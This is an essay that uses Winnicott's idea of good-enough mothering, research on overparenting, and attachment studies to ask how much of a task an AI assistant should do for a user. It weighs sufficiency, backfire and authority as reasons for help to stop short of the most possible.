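# Good-enough parenting and overparenting research as a guide to how much an AI assistant should help

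## Three reasons for a carer to stop short of the best possible care

Good-enough care reliably meets a person's needs but adapts to them less closely as the person learns to cope. The phrase comes from Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst who was describing mothers and infants, and it does not mean mediocre care. Overparenting, or helicopter parenting, is involvement, problem-solving or control that goes beyond what suits a child's age. Psychologists study both to understand families, but their research is also relevant to AI assistants. People now use these programs for much of their daily business, often to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and someone has to decide how much of each task the assistant should do.

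Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to write her job application, plan her meals for the week, and script her side of a quarrel with her sister, and the assistant would do each of these better than she would. Should it leave any of them partly undone, and if so, why?

The simplest answer is that it should finish all of them, because help is good and more of it is better. This is how a maximizer reasons, always choosing the available option that does the most good. Satisficing, a term economists took from Herbert Simon, means choosing an option that is good enough, even if a better one may exist.

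A carer can have three different reasons to stop short of the best possible care. The sufficiency reason is that the person already has enough. The backfire reason is that more help would eventually leave the person worse off. The authority reason is that the matter is the person's own to decide or do. People easily confuse these reasons because all three can lead to the same behaviour on a given occasion. But they rest on different facts, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

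### Sufficiency

A boy has had a good birthday, with friends, a cake and an afternoon at the swimming pool. In the evening a neighbour offers the family free cinema tickets. The boy would enjoy the film, nobody is tired, and there is no school the next day. His father thanks her and says they have had a lovely day as it is.

The philosopher Michael Slote defends choices of this kind when people make them for themselves. In Slote (1985), *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, an office worker who has had a good lunch, and is neither hungry nor full, turns down a free snack that would be enjoyable. The worker does so because things are fine as they are, not because of a diet or the coming dinner. A sceptic may reply that someone who turns down a snack does not really count it as a good, so Slote adds an example with more at stake. The hero of a fairy tale is granted one wish and asks for enough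 money to keep his family comfortable for life. He knows that he would be better off with more, but he keeps to his request when asked whether he is sure.

Slote goes further than Simon. Simon's firm stops searching once it has met its target, but if it already knows of several options above the target, it takes the best of them. Slote's moderate person turns down the better option even when it is available. Slote does set limits to this. Someone selling a house may reasonably accept a good offer of $80,000 and not hold out for more, but if a firm offer of $90,000 arrives at the same time, the seller may take it, because accepting it is not a kind of grubbing, as holding out would have been.

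Slote reports that Philip Pettit, another philosopher, questions whether it is rational to refuse the better option. Pettit objects that a moderate person has a reason to choose moderate wealth, but no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Slote answers that "this is much more than I need" is a reason, though it will never persuade a maximizer. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, uses "satisficing" only for aiming at the good enough purely for its own sake. He finds that Slote's examples of the snack and the house sale can be explained equally well as cases where the person wants the best but gives some of it up for the sake of something else. Tucker thinks that the standard objections to satisficing fail, but also that nobody has yet produced a good argument for it.

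The father at the birthday is harder to defend than the man with the wish, because he is being moderate on somebody else's behalf. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell suggests that the greatest problem for satisficing as a moral view may be that it risks condoning people who prevent further good for no reason, as long as things stay above the "good enough" line. In most families, parents do have a reason to stop short of the best care, because they get tired, money runs out, and there are other children.

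Discussions of parents' rights allow for care that falls short of the best. Saunders (2020) observes in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle* that doctors and courts do not overrule parents merely because a decision is less than the best for the child, and he argues that the threshold for intervention should lie between adequate and inadequate parenting. This threshold is for deciding when outsiders may step in, and it does not imply that parents need only aim for adequacy. *How bad can a good enough parent be?* (2016) counts an upbringing as good enough when its shortfall from the best alternative, measured by the child's interests, is no more significant than the parents' own interest.

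The sufficiency reason is much weaker when extra help takes almost no effort from the carer. An assistant planning a week of meals has no other children to care for, and its maker's interest in a smaller computing bill hardly compares to a parent's interest in raising a child. The reason still applies when the user herself chooses to settle for good enough. If she says she likes her meal plan, the assistant goes along with her and stops proposing improvements.

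Stopping short of the best possible care still requires a threshold for how much is enough. In *Satisficing*, Turri asks whether this threshold is an absolute minimum or depends on the options available at the time. If an AI assistant's threshold depends on its options, every improvement in the software raises the level of help that counts as good enough, so help that is adequate one year may be inadequate the next. An absolute threshold would not rise with these improvements.

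### Backfire

Suppose a nine-year-old girl is learning long division. Each evening her mother gives her the next step whenever she hesitates, and her homework gets high marks. On a test in the spring, the girl cannot do a division alone. If her mother had waited a little longer each time, the girl would have become better at arithmetic, even though her homework would have been worse.

A mother who sees this coming and holds back is maximizing, not satisficing, because she wants the best for her daughter and has noticed that the best by spring requires less than the best tonight. Tucker makes the point in general terms, arguing that somebody who aims at merely adequate well-being now, because that will produce the most well-being overall, is maximizing. This is true even of a person who has learned to aim at "good enough" without further thought, if the habit's justification is that it yields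 the most good in the end. Slote says something similar of the Epicureans, who recommended modest desires as the way to a more pleasant life. Critics can therefore charge that good-enough care in general is maximizing in disguise.

The backfire reason applies only if the extra help does harm. If the girl would have learned division just as well with her mother's prompts, the reason disappears. Similarly, a finished application letter does no later harm to a user who needs one job and will never write such a letter again, but it may do her considerable harm, starting in the first week, if the job consists largely of writing persuasive letters.

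Acting on this reason can also go against the wishes of the person cared for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes paternalism as treatment whose only justification is that it makes someone better off, or spares them harm, when they would prefer not to be treated that way. Few people object when a mother does this to a nine-year-old over long division. But giving an adult half a letter for her own good, when she asked for a complete one, is plainly paternalistic.

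### Authority

A sixteen-year-old boy is going to speak at his grandfather's funeral. His mother writes better than he does, and a speech she wrote would move the mourners more and perhaps spare him some embarrassment. She listens to his draft and leaves it alone, because it is his goodbye to his grandfather.

She can stop there even if she doesn't think the draft is good enough and doesn't expect him to learn from it, since he may not give another such speech for thirty years. Tucker calls this "motivated submaximization". She would like things to go as well as possible, but she accepts a lesser result because of something else she cares about, as a person might when the better option would violate somebody's rights. Tucker says philosophers widely accept that such choices can be appropriate, so the authority reason has a more widely accepted basis than the sufficiency reason.

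It does need a way to tell which matters belong to a person in this sense. *The Service Conception*, a paper on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, sets out two conditions that help. Raz holds that one agent has authority over another only if the second would better follow the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first's guidance than by deciding for herself. Because that condition alone would give an able enough adviser authority over nearly everything, Raz adds the "independence condition", which requires that the matter be one where it is better to get it right than to decide for oneself. The dose of a medicine easily meets this condition, but the choice of a husband does not, even if the matchmaker has an excellent record.

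Raz is writing about commands, while an assistant mostly drafts and suggests, so his condition applies only loosely here. Still, it points to the right question for the user's three requests, which is whether it matters more that the task is done well or that she does it herself. For the meals, the result probably matters more. For the quarrel, there is a fair case that doing it herself matters more, because her sister wants to hear what *she* thinks, and having someone else write the apology makes it worse in that respect even if the wording is better.

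But deciding for oneself includes deciding to hand a task over. If the user knows what she is doing and asks for the script, an assistant that refuses out of respect for her authority has overruled her. Her authority is therefore a strong reason against anticipatory help, meaning help that arrives before she has signalled a need, and a much weaker reason against doing what she asks.

A maximizer will reply that "he said it himself" counts among the good things in the boy's life, so his mother's silence is the best option after all. Slote discusses the same kind of reply in his own work and compares it to a now-rejected argument that a man who dies for others must be pursuing his own greatest good, because dying for them was what he most preferred. If saying it himself were only one good among others, a big enough improvement in the speech would entitle his mother to take over, but quality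 alone would not entitle her to do so if the speech is his to give.

### Three shapes of "more help"

Help backfires if, past some point, more of it leaves the person worse off. On a graph with the amount of help along the bottom and how well the person does up the side, the line would rise to a peak and then fall, rather than rising steadily or levelling off. These invented figures show how a child might do, out of 100, with different amounts of help.

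| Hours of help a week | Steady rise | Rise to a plateau | Rise to a peak, then a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 40 |

The backfire reason applies only if the child's score peaks and then falls with more hours, as in the right-hand column. A carer who stops at two hours there gets the child the highest possible score, because she is maximizing it over a period long enough for the fall to show. If either of the other columns is correct, a third hour does no harm, so she doesn't have this reason to stop.

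The plateau is a poor test of the sufficiency reason, because at two hours the child already has everything that help can give. A carer who stops there gives up nothing, and a maximizer with any other use for the evening would stop there too. The sufficiency reason makes a difference only where the line is still climbing, as when a carer, like the man with the wish, settles for a decent score of 60 although 70 is within reach.

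The authority reason doesn't depend on how results change with more help. Even if the boy's speech improved with every hour his mother put into it, she would still have this reason to leave it to him.

The best amount of help depends on when the result is measured. The more a mother helps with division, the better tonight's homework will be, but her child's score on the spring test may improve only up to a point and then fall. Similarly, a job application may get better with every paragraph the assistant writes, while the user's own writing a year later may benefit from some help and suffer from too much. The best amount also changes over time. A toddler needs a great deal of help getting dressed and a ten-year-old needs almost none, so a carer who finds the right amount will soon need to change it.

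### How to read a correlation

Evidence about which curve is correct often comes as a correlation. The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things follow a straight line. At 0 there is no straight-line trend, and at 1 or −1 every case falls exactly on the line. Suppose a survey of students found a correlation of *r* = .25 between their parents' warmth and how well the students were doing.

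One way to interpret the correlation is to square it. The result, .0625, means that differences in parental warmth are associated with about 6% of the variance, a measure of how much the students differ from one another, in how well they do. Read this way, the finding sounds negligible.

*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) offers another way to read a correlation. In its example, *r* = .32 accounts for only 10% of variance but corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%. *The Binomial Effect Size Display* (2021) gives the two groups' success rates as 0.50 + *r*/2 and 0.50 − *r*/2, so *r* = .25 yields 62.5% and 37.5%. If half of all students are doing well, this means roughly 62 in 100 do well in the upper half for warmth, compared with 38 in 100 in the lower half. With *r* = −.25, the two figures are swapped.

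Both readings describe the same data and are useful, but the second somewhat overstates the result. It is exact when each measure has only two values and splits the group evenly. If both measures are continuous and bell-shaped, and each is split in the middle, *r* = .25 gives about 58 against 42. Either way, many students with cool parents do well and many with warm parents do not.

A correlation is also a poor way to find a peak. If each row of the table is one child, the steady rise gives *r* = 1, the plateau gives about .88, and the peak gives exactly 0. Help matters as much in the peak as in the other two patterns, but the rise and the fall cancel out. A survey that included only the families beyond two hours would find a straight decline, with no sign that the first two hours had done any good.

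A correlation also can't show that help caused harm. Suppose five children score 70 and their parents leave them alone. Five others score 40, so their parents help them for two hours a week, which raises each score to 50. A researcher who then compares the groups will find that the helped children score 20 points lower, a perfect correlation of −1 between help and scores, even though the help raised their scores. Here the low scores led to the help. In other families, a divorce or a long illness can make parents hover and also make a child miserable, without the hovering having any effect on the misery.

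Surveying the same families twice can show which came first, and researchers can statistically adjust for the outside causes they measured, but neither method accounts for unmeasured causes. Randomly assigning the help does, because the two groups then differ at the start only by chance. The same difficulty arises if the heaviest users of an AI assistant write the weakest letters, since people who write weak letters have the most reason to use one.

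## Winnicott's theory of the good-enough mother

Donald Winnicott worked for forty years at Paddington Green Children's Hospital in London, and for most of that time he also practised as a psychoanalyst. His theory of good-enough care grew out of both jobs. It mainly describes how a baby comes to recognise that a world exists apart from itself, and his views on how closely a carer should adapt to the baby's needs at each age follow from that.

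Winnicott set out the central idea in *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (Winnicott, 1958), a paper he read to fellow analysts in 1951. The good-enough mother adapts less closely to her infant's needs over time, but only as fast as the infant becomes able to make sense of her failures and bear the frustration. She need not be the child's own mother, although he thought the real mother had the best chance, because the job takes a preoccupation with one infant that she does not resent. She can also be good enough with a bottle, and by "the breast" Winnicott meant everything a mother does in caring for her baby.

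### Almost complete adaptation

In Winnicott's account, a newborn does not yet distinguish between itself and the person feeding it. When it grows hungry, it vaguely expects something that would help, and at that moment the mother offers her breast. Winnicott thought the baby experiences the milk as something its own wanting has produced. After enough repetitions, it has the illusion that the breast is part of itself and under its control. He described the mother's adaptation to her baby at this stage as "almost 100 per cent".

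Winnicott thought the illusion was necessary. A baby who keeps finding in the world what it was ready for can begin to take an interest in that world. He held that without such a start, the baby cannot even form a conception of external reality. The mother will later have to disillusion the child, but she cannot succeed unless she first gave it enough opportunity for illusion.

Winnicott (1965), in *The Maturational Processes and the Facilitating Environment*, a collection of his later papers, calls this first stage absolute dependence. The baby cannot know that anyone is looking after it. When a mother tests the bathwater with her elbow, the baby has no idea that the water could have been too hot. Much of the care at this age has to be anticipatory help, because a baby cannot ask for protection from something it knows nothing about. The stage is short, and he thought a mother's near-total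 absorption in her baby began towards the end of pregnancy and faded within weeks or months of the birth.

### Failing by degrees

After that the mother's adaptation should loosen. Winnicott called this a "carefully graduated failure of adaptation", and he tied its pace to what the child can manage. In one of his examples, a hungry baby can at first only cry. Some months later it hears noises in the kitchen, knows that food is on its way, and can use that knowledge to get through a few minutes' wait by itself.

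Winnicott lists several ways an infant deals with such failures. It learns from repeated experience that frustration has a time limit, which must be short at first. It gains a sense of process, so that it recognises footsteps and unbuttoning as the start of a feed. It begins to think. It finds satisfaction in its own body, for example by sucking its thumb. It also remembers, relives, fantasises and dreams, and so connects past, present and future.

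If all goes well, Winnicott wrote, the infant comes to gain from frustration, because a mother who fits its needs imperfectly becomes real to it, someone to hate as well as love. Sigmund Freud had supposed that a hungry infant at first hallucinates the satisfaction it wants, which helps explain Winnicott's reasoning. A hallucinated feed and a feed from a mother with perfect timing both appear whenever the baby wants one, so the baby cannot tell them apart until the real mother is late or gets something slightly wrong. This is why he said that exact adaptation, if it goes on too long, "resembles magic", and that an object that behaves perfectly becomes no better than a hallucination.

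In a 1963 lecture, Winnicott added that a mother who cannot gradually fail gives her child no reason to be angry with her, and that a child who is never angry with the person it loves has trouble bringing love and aggression together.

Winnicott's 1951 paper is best known for its account of transitional objects, such as teddy bears and blankets. A blanket lies somewhere between the baby's illusion and the outside world. The baby treats the blanket as something it created, and sensible adults don't dispute this, but the baby still has to reach for it and hold it, because wanting it is not enough.

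His main case in that paper concerns two brothers. Their mother was anxious and rather alone when she had the first, X. She breastfed him for seven months without a bottle or dummy, and he never sucked his thumb. She found him very hard to wean and said that he "had nothing to fall back on". X developed asthma and was still powerfully attached to her as a grown man. She learned from this to offer a bottle feed alongside the breast, and she weaned her second son, Y, at four months without difficulty. Y sucked his thumb, adopted the corner of a blanket, and grew up to have three healthy children. The contrast illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the boys may have differed from birth, their mother's circumstances changed between them, and Winnicott was describing their infancy when both were already men.

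In the terms of the earlier table, Winnicott claims that the peak moves, from a near-perfect fit for a newborn to a looser one by the second half of the first year. So despite the name "good enough", his main reason for stopping short is that more help would backfire. The mother does have her own interest in the change, since he expected her to go back to the office, or to writing novels, about as fast as her child could spare her.

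Children sometimes return to an earlier stage of dependence. A four-year-old who bangs his head may scream like a two-year-old in his mother's lap, then be very grown up again after a sleep. Winnicott describes a boy who was twenty months old when his mother became pregnant and very anxious. The boy stopped using his pot and his words, and later he wanted baths like the new baby's and slept in his parents' bed for many months. The neighbours said his parents were spoiling him. Winnicott thought they were meeting a need, and that parents who do this bring many children through without any doctor. A carer who withdrew help on a fixed timetable would not have met that need.

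### The mother who knows too well

Winnicott's most direct argument against anticipatory help appears in a 1960 paper. While the infant still feels at one with its mother, he wrote, the more exactly she understands its needs the better. Once it begins to feel separate, it becomes able to give a signal. Mothers tend to change at about this point, as if they realised that the child no longer expects them to know its needs without a signal.

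Some mothers do not change as their infant begins to separate from them. Winnicott had in mind mothers who have already raised several children and are so skilled that they do every right thing at the right moment. The infant then has "no means of gaining control of all the good things", because the mother meets each need before the infant can cry, protest or make the little gestures that should bring her help. He thought the child can either remain merged with her or reject her completely, good as she seems. To a child who has begun to be separate, a mother who knows its needs in advance is "dangerous, a witch".

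The girl whose mother prompted her through long division missed practice, while Winnicott's infant misses the experience of making something happen by asking for it. The infant needs the same feed a little later, after it has cried. Winnicott gives no reason here to feed it less or to ignore the cry. Applied to an assistant, his argument would count against a program that drafts a reply to a message from the user's sister before the user has read it, but not against one that drafts the reply when the user asks.

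Winnicott took the idea from his work with adult patients as much as from his work with infants. An analyst's interpretations are suggestions about what the patient's words and behaviour mean, and he thought they should be based only on clues the patient has supplied. Patients sometimes withhold the clues, so that the analyst can do nothing, and Winnicott believed this limit on the analyst's power is important to them. A student may therefore do better work than the same person a few years later. After several patients, the analyst finds it tiresome to go at the patient's pace and starts to interpret from accumulated knowledge or a favourite theory. The patient may admire the cleverness, but in the end, Winnicott wrote, "the correct interpretation is a trauma", and the patient has to reject it "because it is not his".

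The interpretation is correct, so Winnicott is saying that accurate help can do damage by arriving before the person has done their part in producing it. The end of the quotation also comes close to the authority reason, since it concerns whose insight it is. But Winnicott still bases his argument on the damage, and he would not have objected to the interpretation if it had done the patient good.

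His own practice broadly matched this. According to an essay on his work in The New York Review of Books, he warned that too much clever interpretation could "rob" patients of discovering things for themselves. A trainee he supervised was treating a very withdrawn boy who spent each weekly session silently arranging a doll's house scene inside a carton, where she could not watch. Week after week, Winnicott advised her to be there and let the boy know she understood he was leaving her a message. He also saw a girl he called Piggle sixteen times when she was between two and five, and he tried to arrange the sessions for when she seemed to be asking for them most keenly.

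Winnicott did not always wait for the patient to reach the answer. At the second session Piggle asked whether he knew about the "babacar", a thing that frightened her at night. After a few small questions got nowhere, he took what he called a risk and told her it was the mother's inside, where babies come from. She looked relieved. But she had raised the subject, and he seems to have treated that as permission.

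Winnicott's claim about premature interpretation has a weakness. A patient might reject an interpretation because it came too early, was tactless, or was wrong. Winnicott says the interpretation was correct, but only the analyst judges that, and Winnicott himself says not to trust an analyst who has a favourite theory.

### Failure at the start, and failure by design

Winnicott wanted to reassure mothers, and he did think, roughly, that parents need not be perfect. People often take the theory to mean also that a little neglect toughens a child, which is wrong about babies. He insisted that at the start a mother must adapt almost exactly to her baby's needs. A baby whose mother fails it then learns nothing useful, because it has none of the means of coping that make later failures bearable. It can only react, and each reaction interrupts what he called its "going-on-being", the simple continuity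 of existing. He thought that an infant without this support was always on the brink of "unthinkable anxiety", such as a sense of going to pieces or of falling for ever.

Winnicott related the true and false self to how a mother responds to her baby's spontaneous gestures. He linked these gestures to the true self, the source of whatever feels real and creative in a person, and a good-enough mother responds in a way that gives them meaning. A mother who cannot sense what the baby wants substitutes a gesture of her own, and the baby complies. This compliance grows into a false self that hides the true one. In healthy people, the false self amounts to good manners. At the extreme, Winnicott describes a middle-aged woman who functioned very successfully but had felt all her life that she had not started to exist. A mother who anticipates her baby's gesture is much more skilled than one who misses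 it, but both leave the child with something that did not begin with the child.

Winnicott also did not think that good mothers plan their failures. He wrote in 1951 that success in infant care depends on devotion and not on "cleverness or intellectual enlightenment". He found it very strange that mothers with no instruction adjust so well to a child who wants them to know everything one minute and wants to be separate the next. He thought that mothers who have it in them to give good-enough care do better when other people look after them, but he did not believe that instruction could produce the ability. Someone who had learned infant care from books and acted the part, even well, would not be good enough. He wrote that "perfection belongs to machines" and that the baby needs a person who goes on being herself.

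Winnicott's account is a poor fit for an assistant designed to fall short. A mother becomes less available because she has a life to return to, and her child encounters a real person with other things to do. An assistant that could finish a letter but omits the last paragraph because its designers chose a level of difficulty would be imitating only the outward result. Some psychoanalysts have begun to apply Winnicott's ideas to AI, but he mentioned machines only to say what a mother is not.

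Winnicott did not think planned failure worked in treatment either. In a 1963 paper he says of some very ill patients that "we succeed by failing", but he means real failures, often small, that the analyst does not choose. Patients use them to relive an early injury and this time to be angry about it. Winnicott feared that he had failed one woman too soon by spending a month abroad, and had really made her ill.

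The analyst's waiting, however, is deliberate. With the same woman, Winnicott had plenty of material to justify interpreting how his absence had affected her, but he withheld the interpretation because she was not ready. He says that an analyst, unlike a mother, has to be aware of the special sensitivity the work requires. The analyst is therefore a better precedent than the mother for a designed assistant, but supports only a narrower policy of deciding in advance to hold back unrequested insight until the person shows signs of wanting it. Nothing in his account of treatment supports deliberately giving a worse answer to a request.

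### What he based it on

Winnicott said that his picture of infancy came less from watching babies than from the transference, meaning the feelings and expectations from early relationships that patients direct at their analyst. A few of his patients were very ill adults who became extremely dependent on him for periods, and he treated what they needed from him as a guide to what they had needed as infants. He claimed that such patients could teach an analyst more about early infancy than direct observation could. Neither they nor their mothers could give him a reliable history, so he relied on the treatment instead.

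Winnicott was also a children's doctor with an enormous practice, and the closest he came to an experiment was observing infants there. According to The New York Review of Books, he placed a shiny object within reach of babies aged six to fourteen months. Most reached for it and then stopped for a long moment, sometimes looking to the mother. If she gave no sign and calmly let the child continue, the child usually overcame the hesitation, took the object and played with new confidence. He did this for some twenty years and published a paper on it in 1941.

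The observation fits his theory well, since the mother helps most by being present and doing nothing. But he did not randomly assign mothers to wait or step in, and mothers who can sit quietly may have calmer babies to begin with. He also mentions that when colleagues asked for his notes on adult patients he had seen as babies, he could often find the adult's condition already visible in the relationship with the mother, but by then he knew how the patients had turned out.

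The evidence from adult patients is a larger problem. A man of forty who longs for someone to understand him without words may equally be showing what he lacked at three weeks old or what a lonely man of forty wants. Winnicott saw part of this difficulty. In a 1957 paper he admits that some ideas seem true to him while he is analysing a patient but false when he looks at infants in his clinic. He warns that the deepest material in an analysis need not be the earliest, and accepts that observers may prove that a baby of a given age could not have had the experience a patient reports.

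Yet he adds that such proof does not invalidate what analysts repeatedly find, because it shows only that patients have dated the experience too early. Critics who call the theory untestable can point to that sentence. If analysts can answer every contrary observation by assigning the experience to a later age, no observation of babies can count against the finding. Evidence of the good care itself is equally hard to get, since he says that the infant is never aware of it and the analyst has to add it to the patient's account.

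Defenders can answer that Winnicott wanted the two kinds of work to correct each other, and that he told analysts they had much to learn from people who watch mothers and infants. Parts of the theory can also be tested, because they concern things anyone can see, such as whether a mother waits for a signal and how soon she responds. Psychologists have since measured responsiveness of this kind. This defense does not cover the claim that perfect care leaves a baby unable to tell its mother from a hallucination, because it is hard to think what a researcher would measure to test it.

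### The charge of blaming mothers

If health depends on the mother in the first weeks, illness can look like her fault. Winnicott links a failure of early care to schizophrenia and to a later liability to it. He lists autism as a possible consequence of a mother's defective support, though he recognises that some cases involve physical brain damage. He suggests that restlessness and poor concentration may originate in the first days or hours of life. He recalls going so far as to call psychosis "an environmental deficiency disease" in one paper.

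In reply, his defenders can point out that he allowed for heredity and thought most mothers succeed without instruction. He attributed some failures to illness and to the stresses around a mother, and he thought a husband and a supportive society ought to protect her. He told analysts that it does not help a patient to hear "Your mother was not good enough". His BBC radio talks made him known as a defender of what The New York Review of Books calls "the dignity of caring for babies".

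These replies are fair to his attitude towards ordinary mothers, but they do little for the mother of an autistic child in 1962, whose doctor might have read that her failure of support could be the cause. Research on twins has since found that heredity plays a large part in both autism and schizophrenia, and psychiatrists have given up the idea that poor mothering causes autism. Winnicott's mistake mattered a great deal to those families, and he made it by reasoning back from illness to infancy, as he did in the rest of his theory. The argument about waiting for a child's signal does not depend on those claims, but they don't support it either.

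### Does frustration do the work?

Winnicott thought that a child could gain from frustration, provided it came late enough and in small enough amounts. Heinz Kohut, a psychoanalyst in Chicago who founded the school known as self psychology, made a similar idea central to his account of how people change. In *The Analysis of the Self* (1971) he describes a child who at first depends on a parent for something it cannot do alone, such as calming down. The parent inevitably disappoints the child sometimes, by coming slowly or misjudging its mood. If the disappointment is bearable, the child takes over a little of what the parent had been doing. Kohut called this "optimal frustration". Too much frustration overwhelms the child, and without any, nothing prompts it to take over what the parent does. He thought that patients in analysis change in the same way, through the analyst's unavoidable lapses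 of understanding, once analyst and patient have recognised and discussed them.

Howard Bacal, another analyst in Kohut's tradition, disagreed in *Optimal Responsiveness and the Therapeutic Process* (1985). He argued that patients improve because the analyst responds in the way most useful to that particular person at that moment, not because of the frustration. In his view, patients benefit after a lapse when the analyst understands what it meant to them, and the lapse only provides the occasion for that understanding.

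The two accounts often recommend the same thing. Suppose a toddler is struggling with the zip of her coat and her father doesn't help. Kohut could call this a bearable frustration, while Bacal could say that the father is responding well to a child who wants to do it herself. The accounts differ when she asks for help but could just about manage without it. If frustration builds the ability, her father has a reason to refuse. On Bacal's view he has none, unless refusing is what she most needs from him then.

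Winnicott's theory has elements of both Kohut's and Bacal's. The infant who learns that waiting comes to an end benefits from frustration, as in Kohut's account. The infant whose mother is too skilled mainly needs someone to answer its cry, which is closer to Bacal's. The difference matters a great deal for an assistant, because Kohut's account could justify leaving gaps in what a user has asked for, while Bacal's could justify only paying closer attention to what she wants. Both men argued from patients in treatment, where a lapse and the analyst's response to it usually occur together, so we cannot tell from their cases which one helped.

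## What observation of infants and couples shows about responsive care

Psychologists began systematically recording how mothers respond to their babies' signals largely because of John Bowlby, a London psychoanalyst of Winnicott's generation who wanted evidence from outside the consulting room. Cassidy, Jones and Shaver (2013), in *Contributions of Attachment Theory and Research*, trace his attachment theory back to a 1944 article on forty-four young thieves that combined case histories with statistics and linked delinquency to early separations and harsh treatment. His most important collaborator, the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, spent long hours watching families at home, first in Uganda and then in Baltimore.

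### The secure base and the Strange Situation

Bowlby's central idea was the secure base, a carer from whom a child can explore and to whom the child can return for comfort. For example, a two-year-old at a playground wanders off to dig in the sandpit, looks round to check that her father is still on the bench, and goes on digging. When another child knocks her over, she runs to her father, cries on his shoulder for a minute and goes back to the sand. Bowlby thought that a child like this can play at a distance because she expects her father to comfort her when she needs him, and that children form such expectations in their first year from what their carers do.

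Bowlby borrowed the phrase "good-enough mother" from Winnicott. As Cassidy and colleagues explain, Bowlby's good-enough mother responds often enough that her child can treat her help as probable. Winnicott had thought that well-timed failures help an infant by making its mother real to it. In Bowlby's version, an infant can tolerate failures if they are not too common, but it need not benefit from them.

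Ainsworth developed the Strange Situation to observe a child's confidence through the child's behaviour. She and three colleagues described the test in *Patterns of Attachment* (1978). It has eight episodes and takes a little over twenty minutes in an unfamiliar room with toys, usually when the child is about a year old.

1. An observer shows the mother and baby into the room and leaves.
2. The mother sits down and lets the baby explore.
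3. A stranger comes in, sits quietly, talks to the mother and then approaches the baby.
4. The mother leaves the baby with the stranger.
5. The mother comes back, comforts the baby if necessary and settles it with the toys. The stranger goes.
6. The mother leaves again, and the baby is alone.
7. The stranger returns and tries to comfort the baby.
8. The mother returns and picks the baby up.

Most episodes last three minutes, and the researchers cut a separation short if the baby becomes very upset. They classify the baby mainly by what it does when its mother returns. A secure baby may cry hard while she is away, but it greets her or goes to her, calms down and starts playing again. An avoidant baby ignores her or turns away. A resistant baby wants to be held but also pushes against her, and is hard to settle. Researchers later added a disorganised group, for babies who freeze or approach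 their mother backwards. About half of infants worldwide are secure.

In Baltimore, Ainsworth's team had also visited 26 families at home throughout the baby's first year. According to *Environmental and genetic influences on early attachment*, mothers of secure babies had responded sensitively, while mothers of avoidant babies had tended to reject or dismiss their signals, especially of distress. Mothers of resistant babies had been unreliable. The Strange Situation is short and artificial, so some researchers prefer to watch the child in ordinary surroundings. *Measuring Attachment* (Waters, Vaughn and Waters, 2022) has a chapter on the Attachment Q-set, a tool for scoring secure-base behaviour in those surroundings.

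### What sensitivity is, and how much it predicts

Ainsworth used the term "sensitivity" for what the mothers of secure babies did well. A sensitive carer notices a child's signals, reads them correctly and responds promptly and appropriately. Observers rate this on a nine-point scale. A mother at the top of the scale picks up even faint signals and, when she cannot give the baby what it wants, offers something else that it will accept. A mother at the bottom acts almost entirely on her own wishes and moods.

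Ainsworth's examples of mothers who respond inappropriately include one who tries to play with her baby when he is tired and one who feeds him when he wants company. Both get low marks even though they are busy helping. A separate Ainsworth scale measures interference, such as interrupting what the baby is already doing. With older children, researchers often set a task that is too hard for the child to finish alone and watch how the parent helps. A parent can lose marks by taking over as well as by sitting back.

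Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Research Review*, combined the meta-analyses of this research published since 2010, using the individual studies to avoid counting any twice. In 253 studies with 37,444 participants, sensitivity correlated with secure attachment at *r* = .25. The correlations with language (.26) and cognitive ability (.23) were similar. The correlation with socioemotional problems, such as anxiety and aggression, was only −.07.

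As in the earlier example of parental warmth, about 60 in 100 babies are securely attached in the more sensitive half of families, compared with 40 in 100 in the other half. For socioemotional problems, the corresponding figures are about 48 and 52. *The longitudinal and concurrent relationship between caregiver sensitivity and preschool attachment* reports a similarly strong association with attachment in older children. In ten studies with 2,050 pairs, carers of secure preschoolers scored a little over half a standard deviation higher on sensitivity than carers of insecure ones.

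The link with emotional problems may be weak because researchers usually watch parents and children during calm play or over a picture book. Nivison and colleagues note that sensitivity predicts attachment better when the observer has seen the parent deal with a distressed infant. Cassidy and colleagues had made the same point. A baby presumably learns most about whether its mother will come from the times when it needs her.

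Most of these studies don't show whether sensitivity causes the outcomes linked to it. A cheerful baby may make its mother more sensitive, or the two may share genes for an even temper. Nivison and colleagues cite studies that narrow the possibilities. In a comparison of siblings, the child who received more sensitive care from the mother improved faster at understanding words. In genetic analyses, environment rather than shared genes accounted for most of the link between sensitivity and school skills. Trials that train parents to be more responsive provide better evidence of cause.

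### Can a carer be too responsive?

Nivison and colleagues checked whether the link between sensitivity and children's development varied with the child's age or sex, the parent's sex, family income or the design of the study. They did not test whether the link changes as sensitivity increases, so the largest collection of evidence on sensitivity cannot show whether more of it becomes harmful past some point.

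It would be surprising if a mother could be too sensitive, because Ainsworth defined sensitivity as reading a baby's signals accurately and responding to them appropriately. A mother who rushes over and picks up a contented baby has misread him, and observers lower her score. Whether she can respond too much is a separate question, which Marc Bornstein and Nanmathi Manian tested in *Maternal Responsiveness and Sensitivity Reconsidered* (2013).

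Bornstein and Manian filmed 335 American mothers at home with their babies, who were about five months old. They used a detailed record of the film to measure how dependably each mother's behaviour followed her baby's, and raters separately judged how sensitive she was overall. Mothers who responded more dependably got higher ratings, but only up to a moderate level, beyond which the ratings fell. This peak fits the argument that too much responsiveness can backfire, but it is a peak in adults' ratings of the mothers, and the study did not show that the babies of the most responsive mothers did any worse later.

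In *Rhythms of Dialogue in Infancy* (2001), Joseph Jaffe, Beatrice Beebe and colleagues recorded four-month-old babies exchanging sounds with their mothers and with a stranger, and measured how closely the timing of each partner's sounds and pauses tracked the other's. Babies in the middle of the range were the most likely to be securely attached at twelve months, while very loose and very tight coordination were both associated with insecurity. Beebe interprets the tight coordination as vigilance between partners who are uneasy with each other. If she is right, it may be a symptom of a strained relationship rather than its cause, in which case a mother would gain nothing by deliberately answering her baby a little less often.

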